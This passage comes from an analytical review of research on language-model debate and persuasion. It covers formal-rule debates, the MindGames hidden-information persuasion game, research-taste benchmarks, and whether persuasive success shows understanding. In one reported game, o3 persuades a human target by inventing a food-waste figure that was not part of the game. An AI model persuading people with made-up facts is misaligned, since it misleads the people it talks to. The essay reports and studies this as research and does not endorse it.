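| Reply contains a link | +16% | +11% |
| Reply uses more words that aren't in the post | +15% | −9% |
| Reply uses more definite words, such as "certainly" | +7% | No clear effect |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" more often | No clear effect | −10% |
| Longer original post | −5% | −17% |

People were more open to replies that brought in new words, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. These are correlations, but the difference over new words is interesting because a reply that changes someone's mind often raises a point they had never considered, and a model playing the poster can't easily tell which points those are.

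For the same reason, this is a poor test of argument comprehension. Whether a stranger changes their mind depends on their history, their mood and whether they read the reply properly, so even a careful human reader who understood every argument might do little better than 59%. The result is better evidence against using models as stand-ins for people, which fits the earlier finding that simulated opponents responded to a persuader who gave no reasons.

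### Choosing between research proposals

The newest models have also done poorly at a task where experts judge the quality of the reasoning. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between proposals for AI safety research. This requires some of the same skills as debate, such as deciding whether an experiment would support its intended conclusion.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time on the resulting 92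 pairs.

Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with it 60% of the time. Most of the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to 50%, and the lowest scored about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

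One cause of the errors seems to be a mistaken idea of the task. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions said not to focus on how well it did so. The models often did anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right:

0.60 × 92 − 0.69 × 74 ≈ 55 − 51 = 4.

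That is worse than chance, which suggests that the model was applying the wrong standard fairly consistently. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might have raised both the agreement among the researchers and the models' scores.

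A deeper problem with using preferences as the standard is that the preferred proposal may not be the one that would have worked. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead scored models by results. In eight machine-learning tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while the same separate agent wrote the code in every run. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard.

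The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a given score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. So at least one recent model can outperform experts at a kind of research judgement when the outcome shows who was right.

This doesn't overturn the TASTE result. In TasteVal, a model could see that an attempt had failed and try something else, whereas a judge of proposals or debates has to assess an argument without seeing the outcome. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model in the TASTE paper, so the better result could come from the model, the task or the scoring. Running the same models on both tests would help separate these explanations. De Wynter and Yuan's debates and rubric are public, so testing a current model on the original eight criteria would be fairly easy.

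## How models do under formal rules of argument

Robinson and colleagues held debates under formal rules on PERSUASIO, a platform they built, and compared the results with a crowd's opinion of the same debaters. They conclude that models sound persuasive but don't argue well. Their evidence that models sound persuasive is much stronger than their evidence that models don't argue well.

### Six moves and a way to lose

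PERSUASIO uses six moves that Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, collected from earlier dialogue games.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's commitment store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts a statement | Adds the statement |
| Why | Challenges a statement and asks for reasons | None |
| Since | Gives reasons for a statement | Adds the reasons |
| Concede | Accepts a statement | Adds the statement |
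| Retract | Withdraws a statement | Removes the statement |
| Question | Asks whether the opponent accepts a statement | None |

The rules also list the usual replies to each move. A debater can answer a claim with "why?", with the opposite claim or with a concession, and can answer "why?" with a reason or a retraction. Prakken illustrates the moves with an argument between Paul and Olga about Paul's car, paraphrased here:

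| Speaker | Moves | Change in the commitment stores |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | Claim: my car is safe. | Paul gains "the car is safe" |
| Olga | Why is it safe? | None |
| Paul | Since it has an airbag. | Paul gains "it has an airbag" |
| Olga | Concede: it has an airbag. Claim: it isn't safe. | Olga gains both statements |
| Paul | Why isn't it safe? | None |
| Olga | Since newspapers report airbags going off for no reason. | Olga gains "newspapers report this" |
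| Paul | Concede: they do report it. But newspapers are unreliable about technology. | Paul gains both statements |
| Olga | It isn't safe, since its top speed is very high. | Olga gains "its top speed is very high" |
| Paul | Retract: my car is safe. | Paul loses "the car is safe" |

Paul withdraws his original claim in his last move, so Olga wins. But nobody has established that fast cars are unsafe. Paul could have continued the argument by asking why top speed matters if he drives slowly.

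Prakken calls a game "pure persuasion" if the result depends only on what the two sides end up committed to. A criminal trial is different, because a court can convict someone who maintains their innocence to the end. In pure persuasion, a debater who never gives in can't lose, and Prakken notes that many such games let a player keep asking "why?" forever.

### How PERSUASIO ran the debates

The platform had 22 debaters. Thirteen were students at the University of Liverpool, and the other nine were set-ups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, with three versions of each model:

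- In the plain version, one model received the rules, the transcript and both commitment stores, and wrote the reply.
- In the multi-agent version, the software looked up which replies the rules allowed to each of the opponent's sentences. A separate agent drafted three sentences for each kind of reply, and another agent chose between one and five sentences from all the drafts.
- The retrieval version added a persona to the multi-agent one. The software found five claims with a suitable political slant in a collection of older arguments, and a model used them to invent a character with particular values and a style of speaking.

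R-Debater and DeepDebater used retrieval to find arguments and evidence. Retrieval served a different purpose here, because the model had instructions not to copy the claims it retrieved.

The debaters held 192 debates on one UK political topic, some between two students, some between two models, and others between a student and a model. The students didn't learn whether their opponent was a model until after the debate.

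Everyone wrote ordinary sentences, so the software had to work out which move each sentence made. GPT-4o labelled the students' sentences. On 60 sentences the researchers had labelled by hand, the three models tested as labellers were right only about two-thirds of the time. Many of the errors confused "why" with "question", neither of which can make a debater lose, but leaving "why" out of the test raised GPT-4o's score only to about 0.77 out of 1. The software checked separately whether someone had given up the main claim, so the results depend heavily on how accurate those checks were.

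For the second ranking, 3,234 people made 9,702 comparisons, an average of 42 for each of the 231 possible pairs of debaters. Each person read excerpts from two debates and decided which of two speakers on the same political side had argued more persuasively, or called it a tie. The excerpts were four turns long, which probably means two messages from each side, since Robinson and colleagues elsewhere count each message as a turn. The formal result, by contrast, depended on the whole debate.

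### How wins become a ranking

Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into scores. It gives each competitor a score s, and the scores determine how likely one is to beat another:

chance that A beats B = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Here e is about 2.718. It is easier to think in terms of strength, which is e raised to the power of the score:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

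In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Newman (2022) sets the average competitor's strength at 1, so a competitor's strength is their odds of beating an average one. Someone with a strength of 3 would beat an average competitor 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of the time.

In practice, researchers start with the results and estimate the strengths that fit them best. Suppose Ana wins three of her four debates with Ben, and Ben wins two of his three with Cara. The best estimate is that Ana is three times as strong as Ben and Ben is twice as strong as Cara. Ana is then six times as strong as Cara and should beat her 6 / (6 + 1) = 86% of the time, although the two have never met. This prediction assumes that debaters differ only in overall strength. It will be wrong if Cara is very good at getting Ana to contradict herself.

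Robinson and colleagues published rescaled scores, with the lowest debater in each ranking at 0 and the highest at 1:

published score = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

The published scores can't be used in the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate win rates, because the formula depends on the differences between the original scores, and rescaling has changed those differences. Under the formal rules, the top student has a published score of 1.000 and plain Mistral Medium has 0.817. Entering these scores in the formula would give the student a 55% chance of beating the model. If the original scores spanned 2 points, the student's real chance would be 59%, and if they spanned 10 points, it would be 86%. The published scores show only the order of the debaters and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

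### What the two rankings show

The student who came first under the formal rules came 15th in the crowd's ranking, where the nine model set-ups took the top nine places.

| Model | Version | Crowd's rank (score) | Formal rank (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 3 (0.956) | 4 (0.760) |
| GPT-4o | Multi-agent | 5 (0.863) | 11 (0.694) |
| GPT-4o | With retrieval | 1 (1.000) | 13 (0.616) |
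| Grok 3 | Plain | 9 (0.742) | 12 (0.639) |
| Grok 3 | Multi-agent | 4 (0.920) | 3 (0.774) |
| Grok 3 | With retrieval | 2 (0.988) | 14 (0.568) |
| Mistral Medium | Plain | 8 (0.764) | 2 (0.817) |
| Mistral Medium | Multi-agent | 7 (0.774) | 8 (0.701) |
| Mistral Medium | With retrieval | 6 (0.850) | 5 (0.747) |

Multiple agents and retrieval together consistently made models more persuasive to the crowd, as Robinson and colleagues write, but multiple agents alone lowered GPT-4o's score. Under the formal rules, all three retrieval versions did worse than the plain ones. Three models would all move in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so the safest conclusion is that the additions didn't reliably help.

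Robinson and colleagues suggest that the additions make the writing more polished without improving the reasoning. Another possible explanation is the design of the multi-agent version. Whenever the rules allowed a concession, one agent drafted three, and the agent that chose the final sentences may occasionally have picked one that lost the debate.

The ranking doesn't fit very well with the larger claim that models fall sharply under formal rules while humans do the opposite. Models hold places 2 to 5, and their average rank is 8, compared with about 14 for the students. Even the lowest model set-up is ahead of eight of the 13 students. The paper's text also puts six humans in the formal top ten, but its table lists five.

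If the two rankings were unrelated, they would put about half of all pairs of items in the same order.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Same order in both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 78 | 39 (50%) |
| Two model set-ups | 36 | 14 (39%) |
| A student and a model set-up | 117 | 90 (77%) |
| All pairs | 231 | 143 (62%) |

The crowd's opinion did not predict who did well under the formal rules, either among the students or among the models. This supports Robinson and colleagues' view that seeming persuasive and winning formally are different things. Both rankings still showed models generally doing better than students, although their lead was smaller under the formal rules.

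### How firm the formal ranking is

Robinson and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and did no significance tests. A simple rank test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the models and the students about 4% of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the test treats the nine set-ups as independent even though they were built from only three models.

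The crowd's ranking is probably quite stable, because people of different ages, sexes and political views produced nearly the same order. Right-leaning readers' ranking was somewhat closer to the formal one, but there were only 447 of them, and at least one of eleven subgroups is likely to stand out by chance.

The formal ranking is based on much less data. Each debater averaged about 17 debates, and at least 39 of the 231 possible pairs never met. Plain Mistral Medium never debated a human, so its second place comes entirely from debates with other models. Its position relative to the students is an indirect estimate, like Ana's chance against Cara.

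Having 192 debates doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking of 22 debaters. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) derives a minimum number of comparisons for ranking n competitors from randomly chosen pairs, which grows roughly as n × log n. With fewer, some competitors may have no chain of results connecting them to the rest. For 22 debaters, n × log n is 22 × 3.09 = 68, but the formula describes only how the minimum grows with the number of competitors, so 68 debates may not be enough for an accurate ranking. When the pairs aren't random, the number needed also depends on who meets whom.

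The published scores in the middle of the table are very close. Ranks 7 to 11 range from 0.694 to 0.705, so a few different results could easily have reversed their order and changed the number of humans in the top ten.

### Who decides that a model has lost

A debate ended when one of the models judged that it had accepted its opponent's original claim or withdrawn its own, and that model lost. Robinson and colleagues let the models judge this themselves because people also decide for themselves when to give in. They acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others, in which case the ranking would partly measure stubbornness.

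The differences between models can be very large. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of the disputes and GPT-4.1 in 3.1%. If every change counted as a defeat, GPT-4.1 would have won about 90% of the decisive debates:

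28.2 / (28.2 + 3.1) = 0.90.

That could mean GPT-4.1 argued better, but its behaviour in another format makes this doubtful. When the models answered one after another, GPT-4.1 conformed much more readily to what others had already said. Its arguing ability presumably hadn't changed, so how often a model gives in seems to depend a good deal on the format. However, these models were told to find the correct verdict, whereas PERSUASIO told its models to win. It also told them that conceding and retracting were the least persuasive moves, which probably made them more stubborn.

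A model may also estimate poorly whether it is losing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models put their chance of winning at about 73% on average, though the two sides' chances in a debate should average 50%. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, at about 65%, but their estimates varied much more.

Polite wording also makes concessions hard to identify. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that instructions about tone strongly affected how much agreement models expressed but rarely changed their answers. A model may write "you make a fair point" without conceding anything, or abandon its position without admitting it. In PERSUASIO, a model had to decide whether a real concession had occurred, and the Grok set-ups might decide this differently from the Mistral ones.

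A different rule for winning would make the result depend less on concessions. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) proposes games in which every move after the first either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. An attack succeeds unless the other side has an adequate answer, and the player whose position currently survives is ahead. When Olga brings up the car's top speed, Paul has no answer yet, so she is already winning whether or not he admits it.

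A stubborn debater would gain less under this rule but could still put off defeat by challenging one premise after another. Prakken mentions one remedy, a third party who can make the challenger argue against a premise instead of just questioning it. In free text, somebody would also have to decide whether each reply answers the attack, which brings back some of the judgement that the formal rules were meant to remove.

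Robinson and colleagues recommend comparing their results with those of a neutral judge, and have released the debates. Rescoring the same 192 transcripts with a neutral judge and with Prakken's other rule would test the results with fairly little effort. If the models then scored well below the students, their willingness to hold out would probably explain much of their present lead.

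## Whether models work out what their opponent knows and wants

Formal rules record what an opponent has accepted, but not what the opponent knows or cares about. Someone arguing for free buses needs different arguments for a driver who is tired of traffic and a student who can't afford the fare, and may have to ask questions to find out which one they are talking to. Finding that out and choosing arguments to fit takes planning theory of mind.

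Most tests of theory of mind don't require planning. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is out. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it (in the basket, since she doesn't know it was moved). Language models often pass, but small changes to the story can make them fail. A model might also give the right answer because people in stories usually look for things where they left them.

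Ordinary persuasion requires action, but stock arguments can work on any listener. Such arguments seem to account for much of models' persuasiveness, since giving models personal data about their listeners has made them only slightly more persuasive.

### One game, step by step

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game designed so that stock arguments fail. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which increases, decreases or doesn't affect each of three things. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader sends eight messages of up to 300 characters and wins if the target chooses the proposal that the persuader has to promote.

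The game below follows the researchers' example about AI policy, with numbers filled in. The target values safety, fast development and public trust equally, so an increase in any of them is worth +1 and a decrease −1. At the start, the target doesn't know the effects in brackets.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | After two facts | After all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
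| A | +1 | (+1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | (+1) | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | (−1) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C, and the persuader has to promote A. Revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety puts A ahead. If the persuader also reveals both hidden facts about B, the target switches to B, and no further fact can bring it back to A. Revealing only the fact about A also fails, because A and C then tie at 1, and the bot that played the target in the first experiments keeps its earlier favourite in a tie.

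Whether a fact helps persuade the target depends on what the target values. If this target disliked fast development, the fact that A speeds it up would count against A.

Random guessing rarely wins. Two of the nine facts help, two do harm, and the target already knows the other five. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, and either harmful fact loses the game, then

chance of winning = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

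The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The best choice is n = 6, which gives 0.221 × 0.340 = 7.5%.

### Hidden and revealed games

In a revealed game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and can win with a single well-planned message. In a hidden game, the persuader has to ask or infer.

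In the first experiments, GPT-4o identified any facts or questions in each message to the bot, and a script produced the bot's reply. The bot answered questions truthfully, accepted every fact and chose whichever proposal scored highest, but it never volunteered anything. If a message contained no fact or question, the bot replied that it was a perfectly rational agent.

OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its revealed games, in which players could see what this bot knew and wanted, while 124 people recruited online won 22% of theirs. In hidden games, the people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models won 20% or fewer of their revealed games, so the models trained to reason at length had an advantage, but only in revealed games.

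In February 2026 the same team published three experiments with o3, a newer reasoning model. The first reused the bot and the earlier human results. In the second, people played the target and earned a bonus for choosing well according to values the game assigned them. In the third, the targets had their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey. The last column shows whether the difference between o3 and the human persuaders was significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

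| Target | Game | o3 won | Humans won | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | Yes |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | Yes |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | No |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | Yes |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | No |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | Yes |

The 6% is no better than chance. Against people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders in every comparison. Those persuaders were ordinary online workers who got a $1 bonus for each win, so the results don't show how o3 compares with expert persuaders.

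The results with human targets come from far fewer games. Each figure for the bot is based on about 200 games, but the 94% is based on 18, of which o3 won 17. The researchers had to discard many games because the target's first choice, before any conversation, didn't match the target's values. In the third experiment, this removed 65 of o3's 83 completed revealed games.

When the researchers put the discarded games back in, o3 was still clearly ahead of the humans in revealed games, and its lead in hidden games with people's own values became significant too. However, o3 no longer did significantly better in revealed games than in hidden ones. So there is decent evidence that o3 persuaded people at least as well as these humans did, but little evidence that seeing the target's knowledge and values helped it do so.

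### Asking and disclosing

The researchers also counted how often persuaders asked what the target knew or valued, and how many facts about the proposals they disclosed. These are the averages per hidden game:

| Target | Questions: humans | Questions: o3 | Facts: humans | Facts: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Person with assigned values | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Person with their own values | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

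Human persuaders asked the bot many questions and then disclosed little. o3 asked somewhat fewer and disclosed twice as much, which is risky because two of the facts can lose the game if revealed. In the earlier experiment, o1-preview also disclosed facts sooner than people did, averaging 2.3 in its first message compared with their 0.5. People won more games as the conversation went on, but the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

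In one hidden game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It didn't ask whether the bot liked those things until its fourth message, and the bot replied that it disliked both. o3's first three messages had therefore given the bot reasons to reject the proposal o3 was defending. o3 then argued that some effects were much larger than others, which the bot could not take into account, and it lost the game.

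Models had less need to ask human targets what they thought, because the targets volunteered it. In a game about a school menu, the target remarked that proposal A kept student choice high. o3 answered that too many options lead children to pick less healthy food and throw more of it away, and added a figure for the waste that wasn't part of the game. The target came to support o3's proposal. o3 had responded to something the target valued, but by arguing that choice was less valuable than it seemed, which would never have worked on the bot.

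To see how common this was, the researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. Human persuaders succeeded with 34% of the people and would also have persuaded the bot 2% of the time. They too had apparently stopped choosing facts carefully once they faced a person, although people had won 29% of hidden games against the bot, where winning required careful choices. Persuading a human target is therefore poor evidence of planning theory of mind, whether the persuader is a model or a person.

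In the games with assigned values, these people chose at least as well as the bot would have, so the results don't show that o3 tricked them into bad choices. The target made the same choice as the bot in 61% of these games, a different but equally good choice in 20%, and a better one in 19%. In the example above, a target who accepts A without hearing any new facts does better than the bot, because A is worth 1 and the bot would stay with C, which is really worth 0. Some targets may also have sided with the persuader in a tie, which the bot never did.

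The data don't strongly support the idea that o3 succeeded with people by using more facts, which is the explanation for the models that beat expert persuaders through longer messages. With assigned values, o3 kept its advantage after the researchers accounted for message length and the number of facts. The number of facts had no clear relationship with success, and longer messages were associated with less success. But this count covers only the nine facts in the game, so it leaves out details that o3 made up, such as the figure for food waste.

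### What failing against the bot shows

The researchers conclude that people have a causal model of other minds, in which beliefs and desires produce choices, while o3 may rely on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves. They acknowledge that the results fit other explanations, including that o3 has trouble with planning, memory or keeping track of what it doesn't know.

The revealed games show that o3 has part of the ability. To win 65% of them, it had to predict how particular facts would change the choice of a target with particular values. In hidden games, it mostly failed to find out the target's values before it started disclosing facts.

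That could be a habit more than an inability. Moore and colleagues had tried several changes to the hidden game with o1-preview, which won about 20% of the standard version:

- A hint that it could ask about the target's knowledge and preferences didn't improve its results.
- After reading an example of a successful game, it won 60%.
- When it had to choose its moves from a fixed menu of questions and disclosures, it won 80%.

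With only 20 games for each change, these percentages are rough, but a rise from 20% to 80% is too large to be luck. Once o1-preview asked the right questions, it could evidently use the answers. The weaker models could not, since they won no more often even in the versions where they asked more questions. The menu may also have helped because GPT-4o no longer had to read the messages. In a check of 74 messages from the later experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact.

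The comparison with people was also uneven. Each person could play up to five games, and some started winning after their first. A person who lost the first game by talking too much could try asking questions in the second, but o3 and the other models began every game with no record of earlier ones. Letting a model see its previous games would show how much of the 23-point gap comes from practice.

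People also had difficulty with the game. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't fully take in the instructions. Some won every game and others won none. As a group, they did no better when they could see the target's knowledge and values, which is odd if working those out was the hard part. They also kept asking the bot about things they could already see. Perhaps people ask questions out of habit, which happens to help when the information is hidden.

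The bot is also an unusual opponent, since most people give some sign of what they think without being asked. A model trained largely on human conversation may have learned to rely on those signs. So o3's weakness would probably matter more against a negotiator who, like the bot, reveals nothing unless asked than in a friendly chat.

### Tests of newer models

o3 dates from April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Two newer tests cover parts of the same ability, although neither repeats the hidden game.

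Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models produce beliefs through actions instead of words. The model has to make characters believe particular things by directing them between rooms and moving objects. For example, to give Sally a false belief about where her marble is, it has to send her out before moving the marble. Harder tasks require one character to have a belief about another character's belief, or combine up to three such goals.

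For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal was already met and asked the model what each character believed. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

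Three of the models could usually say what the characters believed but failed at least half the time when they had to create such beliefs. This supports the criticism that tests like the one with Sally's marble don't measure planning. GPT-5 did equally well at both and was the only model to beat the human participants, 40 people who had first passed two simple versions of the task. Slater and colleagues describe GPT-5 as less consistent than people across five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding. But its success rate varied by only about 5 percentage points between settings, and with 120 tasks in each, much of that variation could be due to chance.

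GPT-5's result is good evidence that newer models can plan around other agents' beliefs. However, the task doesn't require the model to find out what anyone thinks, because the characters follow all the model's instructions and the model has full information about what they have seen. This makes the task more like a revealed game, which o3 could already play well.

The second test does involve hidden information. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models persuade simulated people in 120 scenarios about subjects such as health and money. Each simulated person was a language model with a secret profile that included a reason for resisting, such as resenting any pressure or seeing the proposal as a threat to their identity.

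Without any special training, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to ask about the target's concerns first, then propose plans and request a commitment. This was closer to how people approached the bot than to how o3 did. But asking first is not enough, since Haiku won full agreement in only 25.8% of the scenarios, even though this was the best result among five untrained persuaders.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade. After each reply, the software put three yes-or-no questions to a temporary copy of the simulated person, including whether the persuader had understood what really worried them. It calculated

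belief score = average over the three questions of (probability of "yes" − probability of "no")

and rewarded the persuader for raising this score, as well as for the final outcome. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of the scenarios, compared with 35.8% for a version rewarded only at the end of each conversation. It opened with a question about the target's concerns about 80% of the time, although nobody had told it to. So even a small model can learn to ask before it argues.

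It is harder to say whether the trained model used the answers. One of the three questions rewards it for seeming to understand, and it might seem to by asking sympathetic questions and then proposing much the same plan to everyone. Liu and colleagues could check by giving the model another target's answers and seeing whether its success rate falls.

The targets were also all language models, which can change position in ways that people don't. In experiments by Moore, Goodman and colleagues, GPT-5 argued with a simulated person about whether felons should regain the right to vote. The simulated person's agreement rose from 1% to 93% when it began almost certain that they shouldn't, but didn't change at all when it began almost certain that they should. A persuader trained on such targets may be learning their quirks, and no one has yet tested Liu and colleagues' model on people.

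## What success in debate shows about understanding

A model that persuades someone to support free buses may seem to understand public transport. That inference has four premises:

1. Some models can sustain a debate about a subject and persuade people.
2. A person who can do that understands the subject.
3. Whatever shows understanding in a person also shows it in a model.
4. Understanding a subject is a single thing, which a debater either has or lacks.

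Therefore, those models understand the subjects they debate.

The experiments support premise 1, at least for conversations with non-experts. Premise 4 usually goes unstated, but without it the conclusion could be true in one sense and false in another. For example, a model might know a lot about buses and still be unable to tell which objections it had answered. Refuting a premise would show that success in debate doesn't prove that models understand, but it wouldn't show that they don't.

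### Persuading people without knowing the subject

Plato attacked premise 2, that a persuasive person must understand the subject, in *Gorgias* (about 380 BC, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation). The orator Gorgias boasts that he has often gone with doctors to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them when the doctor couldn't. He also says that an orator would beat a doctor if they competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician.

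Before this boast, Socrates argues that belief differs from knowledge because it can be false, and that persuasion can produce either one. An orator has too little time to teach a crowd about important matters, so the crowd ends up with belief. Socrates answers the boast by saying that an orator can produce belief without knowing any medicine. The orator only has to seem more knowledgeable than the doctor to people who don't know medicine either.

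This argument depends on the audience's ignorance. Gorgias would presumably lose in front of an assembly of doctors. The persuasion experiments were much closer to the city assembly, because most participants were members of the public, who hardly ever noticed false claims. A stricter test would have models argue with transport economists about bus fares.

Still, unlike Gorgias, who can persuade without medical facts, the most persuasive models supply dozens of facts. In the Levers experiments, most of their fact-checkable claims were rated accurate, which would be hard to achieve across hundreds of political issues without some subject knowledge. But the evidence for that knowledge is the accuracy of the claims, which would be equally good evidence if nobody had changed their mind.

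de Wynter and Yuan reach a similar position from argumentation theory. A formal dialogue model governs only a debater's moves and commitments, not what is going on in the debater's mind. If a model makes permitted moves and answers challenges convincingly, it has done everything the rules ask. They therefore question whether it also has to show that it knows what it is talking about.

However, the rules let an opponent ask "Why?", and how much the answers reveal depends on who is asking. A layperson may accept the first plausible reason. A transport economist can ask why free fares attracted more passengers in one city than in another, and keep asking until the debater can't answer, as examiners do in oral exams. A debate can therefore be good evidence of understanding if the opponent knows enough to find the gaps and tries to.

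### Consistency across tasks

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) rejects premise 3, that whatever shows understanding in a person also shows it in a model. The paper discusses exams, but its argument also applies to debates.

An exam can include only a few of the questions that someone who understands a concept could answer. A few are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that a person would answer correctly only if they understood the concept. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model could pass the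 keystone and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and when the researchers asked whether they rhymed, it correctly said no.

To see how common this is, the researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. These are the results when they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

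| Task | Example | Failure rate in the paper | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a poem so that it becomes a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The paper doubles the classification figure so that guessing would score 1. The models actually classified about 72% of the examples correctly.

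The researchers also had models produce an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. But o3-mini was much less consistent on another task. It had to write new questions related to exam questions it had answered correctly, write correct and slightly wrong answers to them, and then mark those answers. About a third of its marks were wrong.

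These results are good evidence that these models can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it correctly. It is less clear how much better people would do. Mancoridis and colleagues address this question with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than with scores from people. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias, also leave room for disagreement.

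The idea that models are better at producing work than at understanding it goes back at least to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). It argues that people almost always need basic understanding before they can produce expert work, while models train directly on expert work and may learn to reproduce it without understanding it. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both beat people at writing answers but did worse at choosing the right answer from a list. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the other options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. It also wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about the story, it said they had sketched only one.

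Newer models don't always judge worse than they write. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), eight models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly, but their verdicts matched those of a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, 88% to 96% of the time. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got 15.7% of the questions right, matched it 95.3% of the time. But these figures are raw agreement, so a model could score well by finding fault with every answer if most of the answers were wrong.

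Some models tend to find fault. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on definitions from an international standard and on altered versions that left out a phrase or replaced key words. Most models caught the subtle errors but also rejected many correct definitions. The researchers had expected the models to accept the correct definitions and miss the errors.

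Some of these rejections may have been reasonable. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure and training of a neural network, and an expert could object that other kinds of model have hyperparameters too. As with the debate annotators, disagreeing with the official answer doesn't always show a failure to understand.

### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject premise 4, that a debater either understands a subject or doesn't. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and look for such connections in research on the internal workings of models. They distinguish three kinds:

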